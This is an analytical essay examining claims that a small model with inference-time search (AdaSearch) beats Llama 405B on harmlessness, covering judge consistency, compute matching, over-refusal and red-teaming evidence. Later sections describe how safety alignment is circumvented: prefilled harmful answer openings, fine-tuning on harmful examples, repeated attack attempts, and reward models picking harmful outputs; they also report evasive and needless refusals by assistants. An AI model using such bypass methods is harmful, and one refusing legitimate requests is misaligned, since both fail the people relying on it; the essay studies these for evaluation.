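*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that researchers worry too much about inconsistent judges, because most inconsistent verdicts concern competitors of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm to the ranking. Under Bradley-Terry, reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood by exactly the difference in strength between the two competitors. If they are equally strong, both verdicts are equally likely, so the reversal doesn't change the log-likelihood. If one is much stronger, a verdict for the weaker one is strong evidence of an error.

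In one simulation, the judges all agreed with people on 60% of pairs but made their mistakes on different kinds of pairs. Those that erred mostly on close pairs recovered the human ranking much better than those that erred on very unequal pairs, a difference the overall agreement rate would not have shown.

Brocai and Becker then had six language models judge school texts that people had already rated, using 200 texts from each of two collections. On one collection, Gemma 3 4B ranked the texts almost as accurately as GPT-5.4 nano, though its verdicts were much less consistent. Its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.676, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5.4 nano, but it gave the same verdict after the two texts swapped places in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78%. Across all the judges and both collections, consistency on very unequal pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.897, while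 consistency on close pairs correlated at only 0.245. No judge produced a strict cycle, and nearly all the non-transitive verdicts involved ties, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a ranking just because its judge's verdicts sometimes contradict each other. The evidence is limited because the judges were mostly small and the texts were school readings and essays, not answers from competing language models. Brocai and Becker also acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the competitors are all similar, as leading models often are.

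Brocai and Becker's argument is less reassuring about AdaSearch's figures. GPT-4.1 preferred Mistral-7B's best-of-30 answers to its ordinary ones in more than three quarters of cases, so the two systems weren't close competitors by that measure, and Brocai and Becker consider a large mismatch between such systems serious. Their argument also concerns the order of the competitors, while AdaSearch's results are interesting mostly for the size of the differences. Win rates can put systems in the right order and still be badly wrong about how much search helped.

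### Comparing the systems directly

These problems don't arise if the only question is whether the small system beats Llama 405B. Comparing the two directly requires no assumption about transitivity, and Llama 405B doesn't have to be an informative baseline for other models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend this design when there is a natural opponent, provided evaluators draw no conclusions about other pairs. For two or three systems, they recommend comparing every pair. With three systems, this takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside baseline.

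The 73.77% result is therefore evidence about Mistral-7B with AdaSearch against Llama 405B, given that judge and those prompts. It doesn't establish where the small system would rank among aligned models, or how it would do against another model of similar size. Quamar and colleagues draw a conclusion about "models over 50 times their size", but their experiments include only one such model. Testing each additional large opponent would require generating its answers and collecting another 300 verdicts per small system and pass.

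## Is the contest fair if only the small model searches?

The AdaSearch systems used less computation than Llama 405B. Their advantage was that they could discard poor drafts, while Llama 405B was apparently judged on its first answer. To conclude that search makes up for size, we would also need to know how the large model performs with search.

### Counting the operations

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it writes, one multiplication and one addition:

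$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to write 3,840 tokens, roughly half of the about 1.0 × 10¹⁴ that Llama 405B uses to write 128 tokens.

This leaves out reading the prompt and scoring the candidates. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, include both in their formula for best-of-N:

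$$2A(P + NT) + 2aNS$$

Here $A$ is the model's parameter count, $P$ the prompt length, $N$ the number of candidates and $T$ the length of each. The scorer has $a$ parameters and processes $S$ tokens per candidate. The model processes the prompt only once, however many candidates it generates.

If a prompt has 100 tokens, Llama 405B needs another 8.1 × 10¹³ operations to process it, nearly as many as it needs to write the answer. Processing the prompt adds almost nothing to the small model's total. AdaSearch's selector processes about 18,700 tokens in total, because it scores the prompt and the text so far for each of 120 candidate blocks. This takes only about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations because the selector has just 0.3 billion parameters. Overall, the small system uses a little over a third as many operations as Llama 405B.

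If inefficient software made the small model reprocess the prompt and earlier blocks for every candidate, its total compute would be about one and a half times Llama 405B's, which would reverse the result. Quamar and colleagues count only generated tokens in their budget, so the budget would be the same with or without this reprocessing.

Training costs can also go into the count. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, did this when they compared a small model that searched with one about 14 times larger that didn't. If the larger model is $s$ times the size and both train on the same amount of text, the small model can use

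$$s + \frac{3(s-1)}{R}$$

times as many operations per question before its total cost catches up. $R$ is the number of tokens the model will write in use divided by the number it was trained on. For $s = 14$, the multiplier is about 16 when $R$ is 22, but 258 when $R$ is 0.16. A model that answers few questions has saved a lot on training and can spend it on search. Snell and colleagues found that search was generally the better use of computation on easier math problems or when $R$ was low, and that a larger model was better on the hardest problems or when $R$ was high.

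Even this careful accounting left out the compute for estimating each question's difficulty. That estimate, which determined the search strategy, used 2,048 sampled answers per question.

### What should be equal?

Matching operations is only one way to make a contest equal, and other ways give very different answers about how much search Llama 405B should get:

| What to match | Small system | One answer from Llama 405B | What a matched contest would allow |
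|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for writing | 5.4 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 58 answers from the small model |
| Tokens written | 3,840 | 128 | 30 answers from Llama 405B |
| Tokens written in sequence | 128 | 128 | Many parallel answers from either model |
| Memory for the parameters | About 15 GB | About 810 GB | About 55 copies of the small system |
| Price of the tokens written | 3,840 tokens | 128 tokens | One answer from Llama 405B, if its tokens cost 30 times as much |

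The count of tokens in sequence comes from *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025). A model can write many candidates at once, but it has to write the tokens within each candidate one after another, so the longest chain of tokens sets a lower limit on how long the user waits. AdaSearch's four blocks form a chain of 128 tokens, the same as one ordinary answer, with a pause for scoring after each block. Given enough hardware, Llama 405B could also write 30 answers in parallel without lengthening its chain.

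Real waiting times also depend on memory traffic, which *Kinetics* added to the usual count of operations.

The small system had no unfair advantage in operations or memory and could have searched more. It had thirty candidates to Llama 405B's one, but that one answer still took more operations than the small system's entire search, and a second would widen the gap.

### If the large model could choose too

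A simple model illustrates how much a few extra answers could matter. Suppose one answer from the large model is as good as the best of $k$ answers from the small one. The best of $M$ large-model answers is then as good as the best of $kM$ small-model answers. If the small system draws $N$ answers, the contest is equivalent to one among $N + kM$ draws from the small model, each equally likely to be the best. The small system wins at a rate of

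$$\frac{N}{N+kM}$$

With $k = 9$ and $N = 30$, the small model with search wins 77% of the time against one answer from the large model, 62.5% against the best of two and 45% against the best of four. Without search, it would win only 10% of the time against one answer. The small model can therefore win 77% of the time even when the large model is much better and would come out ahead with only four draws.

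If both sides draw the same number of answers, $N$ cancels and the win rate is $1/(1+k)$, the same as with one answer each. This remains true when $k$ differs from prompt to prompt, because $N$ cancels on every prompt.

Mistral-7B's results give a more realistic value of $k$. Its ordinary answers beat Llama 405B's 43.82% of the time, which corresponds to $k = 1.28$. The best of thirty answers, perfectly chosen, should then win 96% of the time. AdaSearch wins only 73.77% of the time, partly because the selector and the judge disagree. The formula gives that win rate for a perfect choice among just 3.6 answers.

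| Perfectly chosen draws for the large model | Small system wins, $k = 9$, $N = 30$ | Small system wins, fitted to Mistral-7B with AdaSearch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 74% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 58% |
| 4 | 45% | 41% |
| As many as the small system | 10% | 44% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what Llama 405B would do. The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, that no answers tie, and that the selector and the judge rank answers identically. It also assumes that the small model can write answers as good as the large model's, which is false where the small model's coverage is poor. The fitted column counts draws as if the best answer were always selected. With AdaSearch's actual selector, Llama 405B might need many more draws to get the same benefit.

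If equal search does cancel out, the five small models that lost to Llama 405B without search would go back to losing. The two Tülu models beat it on this test even without search, so they would still win about 65% and 71% of the time.

There is also reason to think equal search would help Llama 405B less than it helped the small models, because preference tuning often already includes a search during training. In *Xwin-LM*, Ni, Hu and colleagues (2024) generated 64 answers to each of about 96,000 prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the rankings. The tuning raised their 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval by 7.41 points with single answers, but by only 1.05 points with best-of-64. A single answer from the tuned model was nearly as good as the best of 64 from the model before tuning.

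If the Llama 405B in the contest was a tuned release, its one answer may already reflect a good deal of selection. The evidence from AlpacaEval is weaker because the tuned models won over 90% of their contests with an old OpenAI baseline and had little room to improve. But Ni and colleagues saw the same pattern in reward scores on 500 separate prompts, where tuning raised the low-scoring answers much more than the best ones.

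### Small and large, with and without search

An experiment to measure the effect of search on this contest needs four systems: a small model and a large one, each with and without the same search. The AdaSearch comparison includes all but the large model with search, so it can't show how much of the large model's advantage would return if it could also choose among several answers.

Tan and colleagues ran the complete experiment for translation. They applied best-of-N to five Qwen2.5 models, with up to 1,024 candidates per sentence and a small quality-estimation model as the selector. Four bilingual annotators then rated English-to-Japanese translations, using 50 passages for each system:

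| Model size | One translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32 billion | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

Search helped the smaller models far more than the larger ones. When both the 7B and 72B models used it, the gap between them fell from 25 points to 7. The 72B model still scored higher, so size still mattered. The narrower gap in average score is consistent with the cancellation in the simple model, because a win rate ignores how large each win is.

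Tan and colleagues conclude that small models with search consistently beat larger ones without it. In the human ratings, each small model with search beat the next two sizes up, sometimes by less than half a point. But the 7B model with 1,024 candidates still scored two points below a single translation from the 72B model, despite using about 100 times as many operations to write its candidates.

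An automatic metric called XCOMET gave a different result for English-to-Chinese translation. The 7B model with 1,024 candidates scored 79.12, above the 72B model's 77.33 with one candidate. But the 72B model needed only eight candidates to overtake it, scoring 79.46. If the experiment had used search only with the 7B model, that model would have appeared to win.

The same search can also harm one model's output but not another's. In English-to-Icelandic translation, the selector increasingly favored text that switched into Chinese. Scores for overlap with a human translation fell sharply for every model except the largest. If only the small model had searched, readers would have attributed the result to size or search alone, when it depends on both.

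The system missing from AdaSearch, Llama 405B with search, would take relatively little compute to test. Generating 3,840 tokens for each of the 300 prompts would take about 9.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Faria and Smith estimate that DPO-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model takes about 1.75 × 10¹⁹, nearly twenty times as many. For best-of-N, one set of 30 answers per prompt would also provide results for every smaller number of candidates. Tan and colleagues did this by generating 1,024 translations once and drawing smaller sets from them.

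### What other matched tests have found

Many headline results for small models come from tests in which only the small model searches. Liu et al. compared models with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters on mathematics, giving search to the smaller one while the larger one reasoned step by step in a single attempt. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) tested several model sizes with increasing numbers of attempts and found that accuracy eventually leveled off for all of them. It describes small models as rivaling or beating larger "unscaled" ones, which don't get the extra attempts. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) similarly reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with search was about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets.

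When both models search, the larger one tends to keep an advantage, as the 120B model did over the 20B one when both used TSAN. Mistral-Small's lead over a 70B model when both used TPO is an exception.

Agarwal and colleagues gave eight open models the same set of search methods. With majority voting over eight attempts, DeepSeek-R1 beat its 32-billion-parameter distilled version on all four test sets, by 3 to 27 percentage points.

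Their results also show that giving two models the same search method can favor one of them. With majority voting on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B scored 90.0% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, a lead of two problems for Qwen3-32B. With a method that uses only the attempts that finish first, Qwen3-32B scored 40.0% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7%, which put Qwen3-32B fourteen problems behind. A fair comparison of Llama 405B with a small model might therefore need to let each use the method that suits it best. AdaSearch's schedule was designed around the small models, and no published test shows whether it suits Llama 405B.

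A single matched budget can also mislead, because the gain from extra compute varies by benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how results change with more computation per task, using seven benchmarks and up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In the main experiments, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on FrontierMath by nearly 12 points on average. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

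They also split a fixed budget into ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This raised the average from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models gained less from the split on all five benchmarks tested this way, and it lowered the FrontierMath scores of three of these models. Newer models seem to do more with one long attempt, so ten short ones can be a poor use of their budget.

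The study compares generations of models, not sizes, and counting a task as solved if any answer succeeds assumes a selector that always finds a successful answer. The study still supports the suspicion that strong models gain less from extra parallel answers. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models over the same wide range of budgets and reporting the whole curve. For AdaSearch, this would mean plotting each small model's win rate as both it and Llama 405B draw 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30 answers. The curves would show where extra search stops helping each model and where one model overtakes the other.

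### Prompts and sampling settings

Equal search wouldn't make the contest fair if other conditions favored one side. Quamar and colleagues don't report Llama 405B's settings or, for the harmlessness test, the small models' prompt format.

A tuned model is usually trained with a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. Without the template, the model may continue the user's message or give a worse answer. A base model hasn't been trained to rely on these markers, and after answering it may go on to write the user's next message. Giving every model the same plain text could therefore put some of them at a disadvantage. This is harder to judge because it is unclear which release of Llama 405B was used.

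A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, could matter even more. AdaSearch's selector steers the small model toward harmless answers, and the judge scores only harmlessness. Nothing in the paper indicates that Llama 405B was steered in a similar way. An instruction to make its answer as harmless as possible would add a few dozen tokens, far fewer than a search uses. If that instruction closed most of the gap, the small systems' lead would come mainly from being steered toward the quality the judge scores.

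Temperature also affects the two sides differently. The small models' setting of 0.9 suits a search, but when a model gives only one answer, a high temperature mostly adds the risk of a bad answer, with no selector to discard it. Snell and colleagues avoided this by having their larger model choose the most likely token at every step. Agarwal and colleagues sampled most of their models at 0.6 but one at 1.0. If Llama 405B also answered at 0.9, its results may understate what it can do in one attempt.

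### Answers cut off at 128 tokens

The small models' answers stop at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, even mid-sentence. If the same limit applied to Llama 405B, its longer answers could have lost a warning or safe alternative near the end. In one example from Quamar and colleagues, an ordinary answer gives criminal advice and is then cut off partway through a warning. That answer would have been harmful even with the full warning, but in a closer case, losing the warning could change the verdict.

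The limit also suits AdaSearch's method. A search that spends most of its candidates on the opening favors answers that refuse or reassure immediately, and a short limit leaves other answers little room to make up for a weaker opening. Truncation may also affect the judging. In a mathematics example, GPT-4.1 criticized an ordinary answer because it "cuts off mid-explanation".

If Llama 405B had no length limit, the comparison would have a different problem, because its answers could include more useful cautions but also more harmful detail. An evaluator could test for both by letting every system finish its answer, then judging the full and shortened versions separately. Studies that use the same search for every model can still set different length limits. Agarwal and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-R1 up to 32,000 tokens per attempt but GPT-OSS-120B only 8,000, so differences between those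 models' results don't come from the models alone.

### Tuning the search on the test

The small systems may also have benefited from being tuned on the test prompts, since Quamar and colleagues don't mention a separate set for choosing among their schedules. Snell and colleagues guarded against this by splitting their test questions in half, choosing the best strategy on each half and measuring it on the other.

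Tuning the schedule probably can't explain the small models' wins over Llama 405B. When each model was compared with its own ordinary answers on HH-RLHF, its win rates under the best and worst schedules differed by at most about 11 points. A similar drop against Llama 405B would leave all eight small systems above 50%. Tuning would matter more if Llama 405B also searched, because the margin would probably be smaller and only the small models' schedules would have been tuned.

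## Does winning on harmlessness mean the system is safer?

A system can be "safer" in at least four ways, and improving one can make another worse. Its answers may sound harmless. It may rarely give a seriously harmful answer. It may avoid harm while still helping people with legitimate requests, and it may hold up when somebody deliberately tries to misuse it. The AdaSearch contest with Llama 405B measured only how harmless the answers seemed to GPT-4.1:

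| Property | A suitable measurement | Reported for this contest? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that sound harmless | A judge compares pairs of answers | Yes, win rates of 71% to 85% |
| Few seriously harmful answers | Count the harmful answers from each system | No |
| Usefulness on legitimate requests | Rate helpfulness and count needless refusals | No |
| Resistance to deliberate misuse | Let people or programs keep trying to provoke harm | No |

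### How a refusal wins

Search can remove harm from an answer. Quamar and colleagues give an example in which the user asks how to steal login details with phishing emails. The small model's ordinary answer explains how to write the email, create a sense of urgency and link to a fake login page. With AdaSearch, the same model says phishing is illegal, advises against it and explains how users can protect their own accounts. GPT-4.1 preferred the AdaSearch answer, as nearly any reader would.

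On HarmfulQA, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers a model gave with AdaSearch to those it gave without it in 84% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model tested. Refusing is usually the right response to openly harmful requests like these, and selecting among a model's candidate outputs can produce more refusals without retraining it.

GPT-4.1 has to pick a winner even when neither answer is harmful. Its instructions cover only harmlessness, so usefulness doesn't count even as a tiebreaker. Suppose one system responds to every prompt by politely apologizing and refusing, and its opponent gives a harmful answer to 20% of prompts. The refusing system wins that 20%. If GPT-4.1 picks at random on the other 80%, the refusing system wins 60% of all contests. If it picks the apology 70% of the time on those prompts, the refusing system wins 76% overall, about the average for the eight AdaSearch systems.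 A preference for apologies is plausible, since GPT-4o strongly favored added apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests.

Nothing suggests that the AdaSearch systems refuse everything. In the phishing example, the refusal comes with useful advice. The selector was trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained on both can learn to reward ordinary help and polite refusals of harmful requests. However, larger preference models did this better, and AdaSearch's selector is small.

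Another of Quamar and colleagues' measures is weak evidence that AdaSearch made wording more standardized. In DeepSeek 7B's answers on HarmfulQA, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.74 to 0.70 with AdaSearch but rose to 0.77 with best-of-30. More refusals in similar words could explain the fall, but so could many other things, and counting the refusals would be a better test.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's previous assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They concluded that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

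In later comparisons, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. They say this is why the harmlessness scores didn't differ more between a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 had no such instruction in the AdaSearch comparison, and adding one might have changed the win rates considerably.

### Testing for needless refusals

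XSTest, which appeared in the TPO results, and OR-Bench both test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

A model that never refuses would get a perfect score on a test with only safe prompts, so a good test also includes unsafe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. Some of the unsafe prompts are safe ones with the part that made them harmless removed or changed, which tests whether a model distinguishes between the two versions.

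A measured refusal rate also depends on how evaluators recognize a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports results on 913 hard prompts from OR-Bench, counting an answer as a refusal if its opening resembled a standard refusal phrase. By this measure, the base version of Mistral-7B refused only 1.33% of the prompts, or about twelve. The method would miss an answer that politely avoids the question, and it would count one that apologizes and then helps. Still, running this test on Mistral-7B with and without AdaSearch would be an easy way to find out whether the search makes the model refuse more.

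Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, measured both harm and refusals for several search methods. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a strong reward model of the same size, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama with a weaker reward model. The harmful requests came with an attack that supplied the start of a compliant answer. The safe requests came from XSTest, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness on HH-RLHF prompts.

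| System | Harmful requests answered | Safe requests refused | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary answer | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 |
| 8B, best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 |
| 8B, beam search | 34.9% | 1.6% | 8.39 |
| 8B, Lin and Zhang's method | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 |
| 3B, ordinary answer | 67.8% | 1.6% | 7.66 |
| 3B, best-of-64 | 65.9% | 0.8% | 8.11 |
| 3B, beam search | 63.5% | 0.8% | 7.91 |
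| 3B, Lin and Zhang's method | 59.4% | 1.2% | 8.11 |

For the 8B model, best-of-64 cut harmful answers by more than a third and nearly eliminated needless refusals, so the improvement can't have come simply from refusing more often. This is the best available evidence that search can make a model both safer and more useful, though the model still answered a third of the harmful requests.

For the 3B model, best-of-64 made answers more helpful, but the rate of harmful answers fell only slightly, within the variation between runs. Lin and Zhang changed both the model and the scorer, so the weaker result could come from either. AdaSearch's selector is far smaller than either reward model, so it may not match the 8B result.

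Where the model is uncertain about the next token, Lin and Zhang's method inserts one chosen using the reward model's internal calculations, then compares several continuations. This gave the lowest rates of harmful answers. But with the 8B model, it also refused more safe requests, such as a question about Minnie Mouse's home address, than best-of-64 did.

Search can reduce needless refusals because the model often has an alternative to refusing. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model refuses a harmless request, tokens that would begin a real answer are still among its candidates. Its method adjusts token probabilities instead of searching. On average, it cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%.

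Other methods make models safer but less useful. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several training methods. Models trained with one of them, R2D, refused most harmful requests but often refused many more benign ones too. Such a model could do very well in a comparison judged only on harmlessness.

### Anthropic's red-teaming study

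Researchers rarely let people attack both a model with search and a model with alignment training. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), asking 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say harmful things, a practice called red teaming.

The assistant came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four versions:

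- **Plain:** a language model with one example conversation to imitate.
- **Prompted:** the same model with fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior.
- **Search:** the prompted model wrote sixteen replies, and a harmlessness model of the same size picked the best two.
- **RLHF:** the prompted model, trained further to score well with the harmlessness model.

The conversations followed the same procedure as those for HH-RLHF. Afterward, the crowdworkers rated how well their attacks had worked, and the harmlessness model scored the assistant's replies.

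The version with search was the hardest to get harmful responses from overall, and its size made little difference. The plain and prompted versions didn't improve with size either. The RLHF version got better scores from the harmlessness model as it grew, and at 52 billion parameters it matched the version with search. The crowdworkers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

These results imply that the 2.7-billion-parameter model with search was about as hard to provoke as an RLHF model 19 times its size. Ganguli and colleagues don't single out this comparison, but it is a close precedent for AdaSearch's result. It came three years earlier and used human attackers. The harmlessness scores are weak evidence because the kind of model that produced them had also guided both the search and the RLHF training. The crowdworkers' ratings also favored search, although reviewers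 often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

Ganguli and colleagues note that the answers from search tended to be harmless because they were evasive. The study didn't measure how useful each version was on ordinary requests. A small model with search may have matched a large trained one by avoiding the subject.

Fixed prompts can also make a safety measure look better than it is. In Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts, the fourteen examples made models noticeably less toxic, but they made almost no difference against people who could adapt their attacks. The 300 prompts in the AdaSearch comparison were also fixed, and nobody could follow up on an answer.

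### Rare failures

Search and RLHF both made the assistant less harmful on average in Anthropic's study, but many harmful replies remained. A system can score well on average despite a few severe failures, and a small test can miss them all. If a system gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test of 300 randomly chosen prompts has a 74% chance ($0.999^{300}$) of producing no dangerous answers.

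| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | About 30,000 |

A service that handled a million such prompts a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers a day at the middle rate and 100 at the lowest. A 300-prompt test would usually show no failures at either rate. A single failure would lower the win rate by only a third of a percentage point.

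Search can also make rare failures more common. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests from three collections. A safety filter removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model selected the highest-scoring answer from the rest. A separate classifier then checked whether that answer was harmful.

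With one candidate, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were harmful. With 256 candidates and the reward model Beaver, the figure rose to 13.4%. Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, lowered it to 6.8% with the same candidates and filter.

Every answer that passed the filter was harmful in only 1.6% of cases. Nearly all the other failures happened because the reward model scored a harmful answer above every safe one. Beaver did this in 11.7% of cases and Skywork in 5.3%. Whether search makes a system safer therefore depends on which answers the reward model scores highest.

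These results don't show whether AdaSearch's selector would raise or lower the rate, because it is a different reward model and AdaSearch has no separate safety filter. Wachi and colleagues tested only the selection of complete answers. They suspect that steering the text step by step could amplify a filter's mistakes even more.

### The first few tokens

AdaSearch draws more than half of its candidates for the first 32 tokens, and research on alignment training helps explain why this works well for harmlessness. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave models 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from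 85.4% to 1.0%.

A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to give instructions. Alignment training seems to rely on this. Qi and colleagues compared tuned models with their base versions at each position in a harmful answer and found they differed mostly in the first few tokens. Once a tuned model reliably starts with a refusal, it almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer during training, so training rarely corrects its behavior at those later positions.

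This makes AdaSearch's result easier to believe, but weaker as evidence of general alignment. If much of the protection from safety training comes from a good opening, choosing among 64 openings could give an untuned model much of that protection. The first block is also long enough for a complete sentence of refusal. On an openly harmful request, one well-chosen sentence may be enough to match a much larger model.

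The protection is weaker when an answer starts with harmful text. When Qi and colleagues had tuned models continue from longer and longer portions of a harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50%. AdaSearch might cope better, because it keeps selecting among candidates in later blocks and could pick a continuation that moves away from the harmful content. But it has fewer candidates by then, and the small model has to generate such a continuation before it can be selected. Quamar and colleagues don't report a test of this.

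Later research mostly agrees with Qi and colleagues about standard training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also reports that tuned and base models differ less at later token positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, in which the training signal from SFT and DPO stays concentrated on the early tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety alignment of current models as shallow.

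Newer training methods can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training discourages unsafe text at each token position. Its staged method had 2.7 times the effect of standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) also reports a lasting effect on safety prompts, with little change on general ones. Llama 405B predates these methods, so beating it doesn't show that a small system could beat a large model trained with them.

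Even a refusal can run well past the 128-token limit. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a tuned Llama 2 model refuses to explain how to break into a house, and its full answer is 325 tokens long. A test that stops at 128 tokens can't show whether an answer stays safe after that, or whether one that starts with general remarks goes on to give dangerous details.

Checking for harm again later in the answer might help. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply into a harmful answer, then reads the model's internal signals of harm at those tokens. It reports that the signals become clearer as the answer gets longer. AdaSearch doesn't use these signals.

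### Deliberate misuse

People who want harmful answers can disguise their requests and try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A system whose failure rate seems negligible for ordinary users may therefore offer little protection against a determined attacker.

Search can still make attacks harder. *Saffron-1* (2025) tested a search method on Llama 3 8B, with a 1-billion-parameter safety model as the selector. One type of attack succeeded 89.7% of the time without a defense and still succeeded 40.9% of the time with the search. The test limited outputs to 32 tokens, the length of a single AdaSearch block.

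An attacker with a copy of the small model can run it without the selector and get its ordinary answers. Alignment training is built into the weights and can't be switched off this way, but fine-tuning can undo much of it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model on 100 harmful examples, and six training steps raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent both attacks, but it would still need to test how well the complete system resists attacks through the ordinary interface.
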